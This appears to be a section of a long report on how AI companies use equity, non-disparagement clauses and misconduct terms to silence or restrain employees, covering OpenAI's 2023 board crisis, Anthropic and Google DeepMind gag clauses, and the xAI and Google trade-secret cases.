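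At least one person with OpenAI equity has since taken the risk of speaking out. In September 2026, an AI researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew over 115 million views. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left before any Anthropic shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation there, but still held equity from an earlier job at OpenAI. Coxon either trusted OpenAI's 2024 promises or was willing to risk losing that equity to give the warning.

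## Bans on criticism at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI used its departure papers to ban leavers from criticising the company or mentioning the ban, and to threaten their shares. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, also got some staff to promise not to criticise them, but neither made the promise a condition of keeping shares already earned. Their cases give some idea of how much silence a company can obtain without threatening employees' shares.

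### Severance pay at Anthropic

In the summer of 2024, a few weeks after Piper's reports on OpenAI, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had used similar agreements. He said the company had offered people significant sums to promise not to criticise it, under terms that forbade them to mention the promise.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in July that the company had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity" and that nobody had risked losing vested shares by criticising it. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, which give departing employees money beyond what they are already owed, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms from its standard documents since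 1 June. He said anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, had signed one of these agreements. He left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He had no equity that the company could have threatened, and he received a cash payment for signing. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. The agreement exempted disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law and reports of crimes to the police or of regulatory breaches to the authorities. Both sides also had to keep the agreement's existence and terms secret.

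Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise Nanda, which he thought was unusual and to the company's credit. He negotiated changes to other parts of the agreement but did not contest the ban on criticism. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. He had not seriously considered turning down the money and leaving without an agreement, and was unsure what he would do given the choice again.

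Critics objected to McCandlish's statement because it expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could mention them. Habryka wrote that this looked like a straightforward lie, since he knew of at least one agreement that plainly forbade signatories from mentioning it. Nanda confirmed that his own agreement had been "very explicit", but added that McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered confidential agreements of this kind. Other critics asked why Anthropic had waited for Habryka's post instead of disclosing its practice in May, during the discussion of OpenAI's.

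The exception covered only safety, and Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the ban against criticism on other subjects. The company released him from the whole agreement, including the secrecy clause, but did not announce the same for everyone. It told others with concerns to email its personnel department. Nobody has published the number of people who signed. It may be small, because companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and one employee who left in mid-2023 said Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement.

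Once free to speak, Nanda said he had nothing very disparaging to say about Anthropic. He liked the company, recommended its safety jobs to friends and would consider going back. His main criticism was that it might be intensifying the race to build more capable models, and that it owed the public a clearer explanation of its position. The agreement had kept him from publishing even this criticism for two years. It had also made any praise from him harder to trust, as the *Canaries* post had argued about praise from OpenAI's former staff.

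### Why employers ask for the clause

A start-up founder in the discussion argued that Anthropic's terms were ordinary. Severance letter templates he had received from a leading investor and a leading law firm both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, as did the first three templates he found through Google. He also cited a guess from Claude, Anthropic's own model, that 70 to 80 per cent of start-ups used non-disparagement clauses. That guess is weak evidence, but the templates do suggest that a company could end up with both clauses by accepting its lawyers' first draft.

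He explains the clauses by starting with dismissals. Dismissed employees often don't know the full reasons for their dismissal, and the company can't safely give them, because the details may be confidential to other employees or may help the leaver to sue. If the leaver gives a one-sided account in public, the company can't answer without taking the same risks. It therefore pays the leaver to give up legal claims, because even weak ones are expensive to defend, and to promise not to criticise it, because bad publicity is expensive too. The confidentiality clause stops other employees from learning the size of the payment and demanding the same.

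This argument is reasonable for a company that has just dismissed someone and wants to avoid a public quarrel about it. It is weaker when the criticism is about the company's safety policies, since Anthropic could answer a complaint about racing its competitors without disclosing anything about individual employees. An employer can also keep the amount of a settlement confidential while letting the employee say that a ban on criticism exists. The founder thought that employees who cared could have negotiated this exception as a minor point. Some may have been able to, but a later critic of Anthropic reported that at least one departing employee had objected to the terms and that the company had refused to change them.

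### A condition of the job at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military work, including its contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon. Her employment contract forbade her to criticise Google even after she left, but she did so in an open letter and in interviews. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different".

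Another DeepMind researcher resigned that month over the military work, and the two departures led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Some found the same clause. The Washington Post reported on the dispute on 3 November, after seeing one contract and interviewing two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The ban in that contract had no expiry date. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many of the staff had accepted the clause as a condition of employment. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause binds.

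Dozens of employees discussed the contracts on an internal messaging platform, where some openly criticised the clause and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes the researchers as petitioning their bosses to remove the clause. The campaign seems to have been looser than "petitioning" suggests, since the coverage gives neither a text nor a number of signatures. By contrast, more than 600 employees had signed a letter against the Pentagon contract that spring.

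Google replied that it does not enforce the ban against former employees. It had recently changed its contracts for new staff, but Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) ("Google is developing powerful AI. Employees demand the right to warn") reports that the company removed only the part that extended the ban beyond employment. The workers wanted Google to amend existing contracts too, which it had left unchanged. One of them told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

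Google may not have planned this. The clause could have stayed in old contracts because nobody removed it, much as Anthropic's seems to have begun as boilerplate. But by November Google knew about the problem and had already written a version of the contract without the lifetime ban, so it could have sent existing staff a short letter of amendment. Until it does, employees who leave have to rely on an executive's assurance, which English courts will sometimes hold a company to but is much less certain than a signed change to the contract. The assurance also doesn't help people who still work at Google, including the two who spoke to the Post.

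Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, even after they leave, but does not protect every public criticism. An engineer who objects to a lawful military contract is therefore little better protected than the signatories of the 2024 open letter.

Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. Liguori had tried to raise hers inside the company, though by less formal routes. According to Breese, a senior manager refused her request to discuss the Israeli contract at a team meeting, and links to news articles that she posted internally disappeared if they contained the word "genocide", on the ground that company policy prohibited aggressive language. In 2024, Anthropic's McCandlish had also pointed to an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the company's safety policy.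 Reports went first to McCandlish, who was responsible for that policy. An employee worried about him could go to the board through Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. Such channels can correct a mistake that managers would want to know about, but they are less useful to an employee who objects to a decision the managers made deliberately.

Many of Liguori's colleagues apparently learned of the clause, or remembered it, only after she resigned, so it can't have restrained them much before then. The publicity then made the clause more frightening for a time. On 21 October Andreas Kirsch, a machine-learning researcher, wrote on X that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and military uses because of their contracts. Google's assurance two weeks later should have reduced the fear, at least among people about to leave. Liguori distinguished between "our perception of the boundaries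 and the real boundaries" in an interview for Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026).

### What silence costs the employee and the company

A researcher who values the freedom to criticise a former employer at $50,000 will refuse $30,000 in severance for a promise of silence, and be no worse off than before the offer. The same researcher will sign for $100,000, and the company will have paid for the silence it gets. The researcher also decides when leaving, already knowing most of what there might be to criticise. People with serious criticisms will tend to hold out for more, so a standard severance offer mostly buys silence from people with little to say. Nanda fits this pattern. Someone who has just lost a job and has rent to pay may not hold out, and neither the company nor the employee has to consider what the public loses by not hearing the criticism.

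The company can get the promise much more cheaply by asking for it at hiring. A recruit who sees a one-in-twenty chance of ever wanting to criticise the company would value the freedom to do so at only $2,500, which is trivial beside the salary at a leading AI company. Few people would turn down the job over the clause, and many would not notice it. If the employee discovers something alarming three years later, that freedom becomes worth $50,000 or more, but the employee has already given it away. A recruit can at least refuse and work elsewhere, if other good employers don't use the same clause.

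OpenAI asked employees for a non-disparagement promise as they left, when they knew the most about the company, yet it did not have to pay them to agree. A researcher who believed the threat to $2 million in vested units would sign without payment, even if they valued the freedom to criticise at $1 million, more than any ordinary severance offer. The threat therefore gave OpenAI leverage over the people most likely to refuse Anthropic's cash.

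Shares also change who has to go to court. OpenAI could cancel units without suing first. If Nanda had broken his promise, or if Google had decided to act against Liguori, the company would ordinarily have had to sue, draw attention to the criticism and show what harm it had done. Those are good reasons for a company not to sue, but the cost of defending such a case could still ruin an individual, and Liguori was right to take it seriously.

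None of the three companies needed a ban on criticism to protect its technology, because someone who copies model weights already breaks confidentiality duties and probably the criminal law. The clauses at Anthropic and Google, where no shares were at stake, could restrain only speech.

Secrecy was harmful even when no shares were under threat. Google's staff found the same clause in their contracts and were discussing it with one another within about two weeks of Liguori's resignation. People who signed Anthropic's agreements could not lawfully tell one another that they had. Nanda obtained his release only two years after he left, in a discussion that an outsider's post had started.

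## Employee shares and the removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

Shares influence employees even when nobody threatens to take them away, because employees want the company to keep its value and want a chance to sell. In November 2023 this gave almost everyone at OpenAI a financial reason to oppose the board, the only body that could dismiss the chief executive. Almost all of them did oppose it, and the board gave way within five days. It is harder to establish how much the shares contributed to this outcome.

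### From the dismissal to the letter

OpenAI's for-profit business answered to the board of its non-profit parent, which then had six members. On Friday 17 November, four of them dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. The four were Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Their only public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them.

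Some of their evidence came from inside the company, in a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written at the request of the other three. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the October 2025 testimony in which he described the memo under oath. He had sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and had kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever was in effect a whistleblower to the people whose job was to check the chief executive, and at first they did what he wanted.

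Late on Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to any employees who wanted to follow. On Monday the staff wrote in an open letter to the board that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. The reported number of signatures grew through the day. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported about 500, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported more than 700 out of 770 employees, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported more than 730. The final count was 745, or 97 per cent of the staff. Sutskever also signed, although he was still one of the directors the staff wanted to resign.

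By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after lawyers for the new board concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

### The pending share sale

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman during a tender offer in which investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital planned to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December, that the money had not yet arrived, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was still pressing ahead, on the assumption that it could lure Altman back.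 Thrive was also leading investors' efforts to bring him back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The sale went ahead after he returned.

Employees had a lot to lose. The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* reported that an earlier sale, completed in 2023, had valued the company at roughly $27 billion. Units worth $1 million at that price would have been worth about $3.2 million at the new one, ignoring dilution. During the talks about moving the team to Microsoft, Lightcap, the chief operating officer, put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) took these figures from a text exchange that emerged from Musk's lawsuit. The $25 billion figure, which excludes Sutskever, averages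 about $32 million per employee.

*OpenAI governance by force*, an analysis by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that OpenAI's technical staff made at least $925,000 a year, only about a third of it in cash. It argues that the growth of the rest, which was in shares, depended on Altman's success at raising money. On this view, the board threatened most of these employees' pay when it dismissed the company's best fundraiser.

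OpenAI's directors were supposed to put its mission ahead of profit, but they relied on employees who held units in the company. They could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make Thrive buy anyone's shares or make the staff stay. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled executives telling the board after the dismissal that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying, in substance, that it would be consistent. This view is defensible, since a charity set up to make a technology safe might do more good by closing a dangerous business than by keeping it open. But an employee about to sell $2 million of units would lose that money if the company failed, so a board prepared to let that happen can expect resistance from anyone the company pays in shares.

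### Why the staff could threaten to leave

OpenAI's departure terms let it cancel vested units or block their sale when an employee left, so on paper it held a hostage from each of these employees. A researcher who threatened on their own to leave for Microsoft would have had to take that risk seriously.

The directors do not appear to have used this power, and it would have been of little use against 745 people at once. Units in an AI company with 25 employees left would have been worth very little, so cancelling them would have taken little more from the people who had gone. Such a hostage can work against one employee because the others stay and keep the shares valuable.

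Microsoft could also have compensated employees for the shares they forfeited. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified in May 2026 that it might have cost nearly $25 billion to hire Altman, his leadership team and many of the employees while matching their pay and equity expectations, The American Bazaar reported. Employees have little reason to fear forfeiting shares that their next employer will replace. Toner told the court that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella explained the offer by saying that the employees were already planning to leave and he wanted to stop recruiters from hiring them away.

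If Microsoft was ready to pay for everyone's shares, the staff had less reason to worry about the Thrive sale. But it is unclear how much they knew of Microsoft's calculation, which was an internal estimate and not a signed offer. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarises interviews by Business Insider, reports that current and former employees disliked the idea of moving to Microsoft, partly because of its culture and partly because they might lose money. One unnamed employee said millions of dollars were at stake. By this account, the staff wanted their old company back, with its share sale, and threatened to join Microsoft mainly to frighten the board.

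### Other reasons to sign

The staff also had reasons to be angry that were unrelated to their shares. They learned on a Friday that a chief executive many of them admired had gone, and by Monday the board had still not properly explained why. In their letter, they criticised how the directors had handled the dismissal and called them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Nadella testified that he, too, "never got clarity" about what Altman had supposedly concealed, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Altman told the same court that the board had offered him little justification, Quartz (2026) reported.

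*OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) treats the revolt as a case of lost trust. A 2025 book on OpenAI by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey also suggests this. According to a summary of her account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors had come to distrust Altman but failed to persuade the executives and employees that he should go. They had a 52-page memo that might have helped. Perhaps it would have changed few minds among people waiting for Thrive's money, but this is unknown because the board never tried using it.

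Loyalty to Altman would explain why the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft when Salesforce and others were also offering them jobs. Employees who thought OpenAI was doing the most important work in the world would have wanted to save it even if they owned no units.

Employees also faced pressure from colleagues. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a LessWrong discussion, one outsider imagined a frightened employee whose colleagues were pushing a "costless way to maybe avert" the company's collapse as more and more people signed. Each employee's best choice depended on how many others had signed. The first ten people to sign risked the board's anger, whereas the last hundred risked almost nothing by signing and perhaps quite a lot by refusing. Another outsider called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each person does best by making the same choice whatever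 the others do. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

Toner described something similar at the top of the company. The board had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she then signed the letter against the board. In a deposition quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner said that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and had not realised that "she was the wind".

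Money may also have added to the peer pressure to sign. Once 700 people had signed, one more name could hardly affect whether Altman returned, so an employee with $2 million in units gained almost nothing financially by signing. But colleagues also had units, and might have resented anyone who seemed willing to put them at risk. Even an employee who cared little about money could therefore have signed to avoid that resentment.

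Not everyone who signed had shares to sell that December. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time of the previous tender and 770 in November, so at least 370 had joined since. Only 25 employees did not sign, so at least 345 of the newcomers did. Most had presumably earned few or no units they could sell to Thrive, so the immediate sale does not explain well why they signed. But they had unvested units, whose eventual value also depended on the company surviving.

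### What Sutskever and Altman said later

Lightcap's figures imply that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares, which Heath thinks probably made him OpenAI's largest individual shareholder. Sutskever nevertheless voted to dismiss Altman. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had been concerned that weekend about losing his equity, he replied, "I was not concerned." He said he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". He gave the same reason for signing the letter at the trial in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

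Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way" about the chief executive's removal. If so, he probably did not think that his vote was putting $4 billion at risk, and the vote is only weak evidence that a very large shareholding need not stop someone from acting against a chief executive. He changed sides once the money was clearly at risk. His explanation could still be true, because he would have lost both his fortune and the laboratory he had helped to build if OpenAI had collapsed, and he could sincerely have cared only about the laboratory.

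He had a financial interest in OpenAI. By the time of the trial his stake was worth about $7 billion, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Musk's team asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of his shares. The judge refused but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him, AI News reported. The jury later rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so it did not decide why Altman returned.

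Altman held no true equity in OpenAI at the time, an investor told Fortune (2023). The staff's shares could still strengthen his position. He later said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

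### Whom shares bind employees to

Employees who hold shares have reason to support whatever protects the shares' value and whoever controls their next chance to sell. At OpenAI in November 2023, both gave them reason to support Altman. If Thrive had instead discovered a fraud and refused to buy until Altman left, the same shares would have given 770 people a reason to support the board, and a whistleblower who exposed the fraud might have been popular with them.

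The timing also mattered because the directors acted about two weeks before the share sale was due to end, when employees had been promised a price but had not yet been paid. Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced. If the directors had waited until January, many employees would have had their money and less to fear from the chief executive's dismissal, although their remaining units would still have tied them to the company's success. A board that wants to keep its power to dismiss a chief executive has good reason not to use it during such a sale.

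The revolt shows that a board with full legal authority can lose to its own staff, and the reports of the share sale show that the staff had a strong financial interest in winning. But this one episode can't show how much the money mattered, because loyalty, anger and fear also gave employees reason to sign, and with 97 per cent signing, too few refused to allow a useful comparison.

The order in which people signed would be better evidence of their motives, if someone could match it with what each of them owned. If money was the main motive, employees with the most to sell in December should have been among the first 500 to sign, ahead of colleagues of the same rank on the same team who had less to sell. Former employees had no manager to please and no colleagues at the next desk, so strong support for Altman among those who still held units, and much weaker support among those who had sold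 everything, would also suggest a financial motive.

Resignations after the sale might also help show why employees had stayed. The tender round that ended in March 2024 was apparently Thrive's, and Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo all left that spring. If the employees who sold the most went on to leave at an unusually high rate, they had probably stayed more for their units than out of loyalty. Three departures are far too few to show this, and people leave for other reasons. Sutskever, for example, testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company.

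## Misconduct clauses at SpaceX and the xAI engineer accused of copying files

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had share terms that listed dishonesty as a trigger, which makes them closer to a hostage against a rogue insider than the bans on criticism at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The terms are relevant to AI because SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026. Five months earlier, xAI had sued one of its first engineers for allegedly copying secret files on the day he finished selling about $7 million of shares.

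### Dishonesty, as SpaceX judges it

In 2024 TechCrunch reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that SpaceX could bar current and former employees from its tender offers if they had committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or broken its written policies, among other reasons. SpaceX usually held two tenders a year. Anyone it barred would have had to wait for a stock market listing to sell their shares, and SpaceX had warned staff in writing that there might never be one.

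SpaceX could also buy back vested shares from anyone who left, for any reason, within six months of their departure. If it had fired the person "for cause", which usually means for serious fault such as theft or fraud, it could pay $0 a share. TechCrunch gave no price for the other buybacks. If SpaceX paid the market price, leavers lost only the later growth in the shares' value. Mary Russell, a lawyer and stock options expert, told TechCrunch that excluding people from a tender for misconduct sounded unusual. She also thought it unusual for a venture-backed start-up to be able to buy back vested shares from people it had not fired for misconduct.

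The $0 buyback resembles the pension in Becker and Stigler's scheme, which police officers lost if their employer caught them taking bribes. An engineer caught selling SpaceX's rocket designs could lose years of pay along with the job. But SpaceX had a lot of discretion over who else could lose their pay. TechCrunch wrote that the tender ban applied to people "deemed to have committed" dishonesty. It did not say who decided this, but it was presumably SpaceX, which ran the sales and had given itself the right to exclude people. An employee who disagreed would have had to take the company to court or arbitration.

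The trigger for breaking company policy is even broader, because a large employer has written policies on everything from expenses to contact with reporters. The same clause could cover an engineer who copied designs and one who answered a journalist's question. One former employee told TechCrunch that the terms "keep everyone under their control, even if they have left the company". The same person said that SpaceX tried to get leavers to sign a non-disparagement agreement "either with a carrot, or a stick if they have one". This is one anonymous account, and SpaceX did not answer TechCrunch's questions. If the account is accurate, a clause against dishonesty also helped SpaceX keep former employees quiet, much as OpenAI's control of its tenders did.

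Former TikTok employees, whose share terms included a disparagement clause, suspected something similar. Fortune (2024) reported that several had not received the company's latest offer to buy back shares, and that they saw a correlation between the people left out and the people who had complained about TikTok. Their evidence is weak because it came from a group chat of more than 300 former workers with grievances, where nearly everyone had complained about something. One former employee said he knew of nobody whose shares TikTok had seized over the clause.

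The employer decides whom to dismiss and what reason to give, so dismissal for cause is a less narrow trigger than it looks. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. No court has ruled on his claim, and nothing in the report suggests that he lost vested shares. But terms like those TechCrunch described carry the same danger for whistleblowers as OpenAI's power to take units from people it dismissed.

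### Whether the terms reach xAI's staff

SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed on the stock market on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The AI business has been called SpaceXAI since July. Its staff now have the same ultimate employer as SpaceX's engineers, but not necessarily the same share terms.

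When TechCrunch published its report, SpaceX was granting shares under a 2015 plan. SpaceX's *2024 Equity Incentive Plan* (2024) replaced that plan in December 2024. Earlier awards kept their terms, but SpaceX made no new ones under the old plan, so people who joined through the merger can't have received awards under it. Many hold restricted stock units that xAI granted under its own 2025 plan, and these units remained outstanding after the merger. TechCrunch's report is evidence about the older SpaceX awards, but it does not establish that SpaceX could buy back an xAI researcher's shares for nothing.

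The listing also made the tender ban much less important, since shareholders can now sell on the exchange once any lock-up ends. An engineer with SpaceX shares from before 2025 might still face the buyback if that right survived the listing.

### Skype's vested options

Skype used a harsher version of the buyback in 2011. An investor group led by the private equity firm Silver Lake had bought the company from eBay in 2009 and obtained the right to repurchase employees' shares at the price on the day of the grant, according to Om.co. If an employee had an option to buy at $100 and the shares were now worth $300, Skype could pay $100 and leave the employee with no gain.

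Yee Lee joined Skype in March 2010 with options on 750 shares that vested over five years. He resigned about a year later to join a start-up and assumed he could keep the fifth that had vested, Fortune (2011) reported. Skype's lawyers told him in a letter that his options had "no financial value". Lee published the letter on his blog, Framethink (2011), and complained that the board had "slipped in" the clause responsible, which applied to employees who resigned or were fired for cause. But Primack (2011) pointed out in *Skype's stock situation* that Lee had signed an agreement containing the clause.

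Skype took the value of vested options, which OpenAI apparently never did. But Skype's clause would have done little to stop a departing employee from stealing. Lee lost his options by resigning, and he would have lost the same options if he had also taken Skype's source code.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers, and helped develop and train Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which began its lawsuit against him that August, alleges that he had access to components across its entire technology. The company paid him partly in options and shares.

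By xAI's account, it arranged the sale of more than $4.7 million of Li's shares in June 2025, and he received the money on 23 July. He then persuaded it to arrange another sale, for $2.2 million, which paid out on 25 July. xAI says it agreed because it wanted to retain him. It alleges that the same day, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs to hide this. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate stating he had returned all of xAI's documents.

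xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from security software. It wrote to Li that day to demand the files. According to the complaint, he admitted taking them in two meetings and a handwritten note, with his lawyer present, but did not hand over the password to the most important account, which he had changed on the day of the demand. xAI sued him for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unauthorised access to data and fraud.

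The court has established much less than this. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), dated 2 September, Judge Rita Lin found that xAI's evidence met the requirements for temporary relief, which a judge can grant without deciding which side is right. She ordered Li to surrender his devices and accounts for inspection. She also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing it with a competitor's employees, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information.

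Li also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). At the hearing, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue an order but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself. The order let Li object on that ground to surrendering his devices and answering questions.

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 and an amended version on 15 June, this time for good. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Konduparty (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that Li had never worked there and that it neither wanted nor possessed xAI's secrets. The ruling left open whether Li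 took the files. That remains an allegation, as there appears to be no public final judgment in xAI's case against him.

### What the dates suggest

If xAI's dates are right, Li copied the files after the company had lost its power over the $7 million. That would fit with the shares having restrained him until they were safely sold. But the timing also has a more ordinary explanation. Someone who has accepted another job will want to sell shares before resigning and will lose access to the files afterwards, so the sale and the copying both tend to happen in the last few days. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

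On either explanation, SpaceX's terms would have come too late for the shares he had sold. xAI based its two contract claims on the confidentiality agreement and the leaving certificate. Neither claim relied on a right to recover the money from the share sales, though such a right could have given xAI something to seize. xAI says it found the copying 17 days after the second payment, so even a rule that held back part of the price for a month would have left some of the money unpaid at that point.

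Li probably gave up some shares as well. If xAI used the usual four-year vesting schedule, he left after 17 months with nearly two-thirds of his grant unvested. A new employer can replace forfeited shares, as Microsoft considered doing for OpenAI's staff in 2023, but it can't easily make up for a court order against working in the field. The job at OpenAI, which Li never took up, may have been worth more to him than any shares he had left. His career was in effect another hostage, and someone who plans to steal files can't sell a career first, as they could sell shares.

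### Linwei Ding and the criminal law

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. While he still worked there, a Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. He downloaded the files to his computer that December, shortly before leaving Google.

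In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000, according to Business Today. Ding is appealing,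 and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Google's shares trade publicly, so Ding could have sold any vested shares long before he left, and none of the reports mentions a clause that threatened them. The case went ahead without a hostage and was slow, taking about two and a half years from the first indictment to the sentence. It cost Ding at most about $215,000 in restitution and fine, whichever figure for the fine is right. A company able to cancel $2 million of his shares could have imposed a penalty nine times as large within days.

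On the other hand, Ding had a public trial and a judge who corrected the jury on half of the counts. An employee under terms like SpaceX's would have no such protection unless they sued. The criminal trial could also send Ding to prison, which no share agreement can do. He still kept copying files for a year, even though each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, perhaps because he thought Google would never notice.

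### A critic, a thief and someone who wants control

Suppose three employees each have $2 million in vested shares, their contract lets the company take the shares for criticism as well as theft, and the company does so whenever it identifies a breach. The figures in this example are invented.

The first employee wants to publish an article saying that the company's safety testing is inadequate. It will carry the employee's name, so the company is certain to identify the breach. The employee will earn nothing from the article but would have paid $50,000 for the freedom to publish it. The second employee wants to copy model weights for a competitor in return for $1 million, and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The third wants to take control of the company's most powerful system. This employee has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, values success at $1 billion, and will lose the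 shares if the attempt fails.

| Employee | Expected gain | Chance of losing the shares | Expected loss of shares | Does the hostage deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public critic | $50,000 in personal value | Certain | $2,000,000 | Yes |
| Covert thief, before selling | $1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | $200,000 | No |
| Covert thief, after selling | $1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | $0 | No |
| Person seeking control | $10,000,000 | 99 in 100 | $1,980,000 | No |

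Under the condition G < p × H, the same $2 million deters the two people unequally. The critic's expected loss is the full amount, while the thief's is a tenth of it. To deter this thief, the company would need a hostage of more than $10 million, and the critic would then face a loss 200 times the value of speaking.

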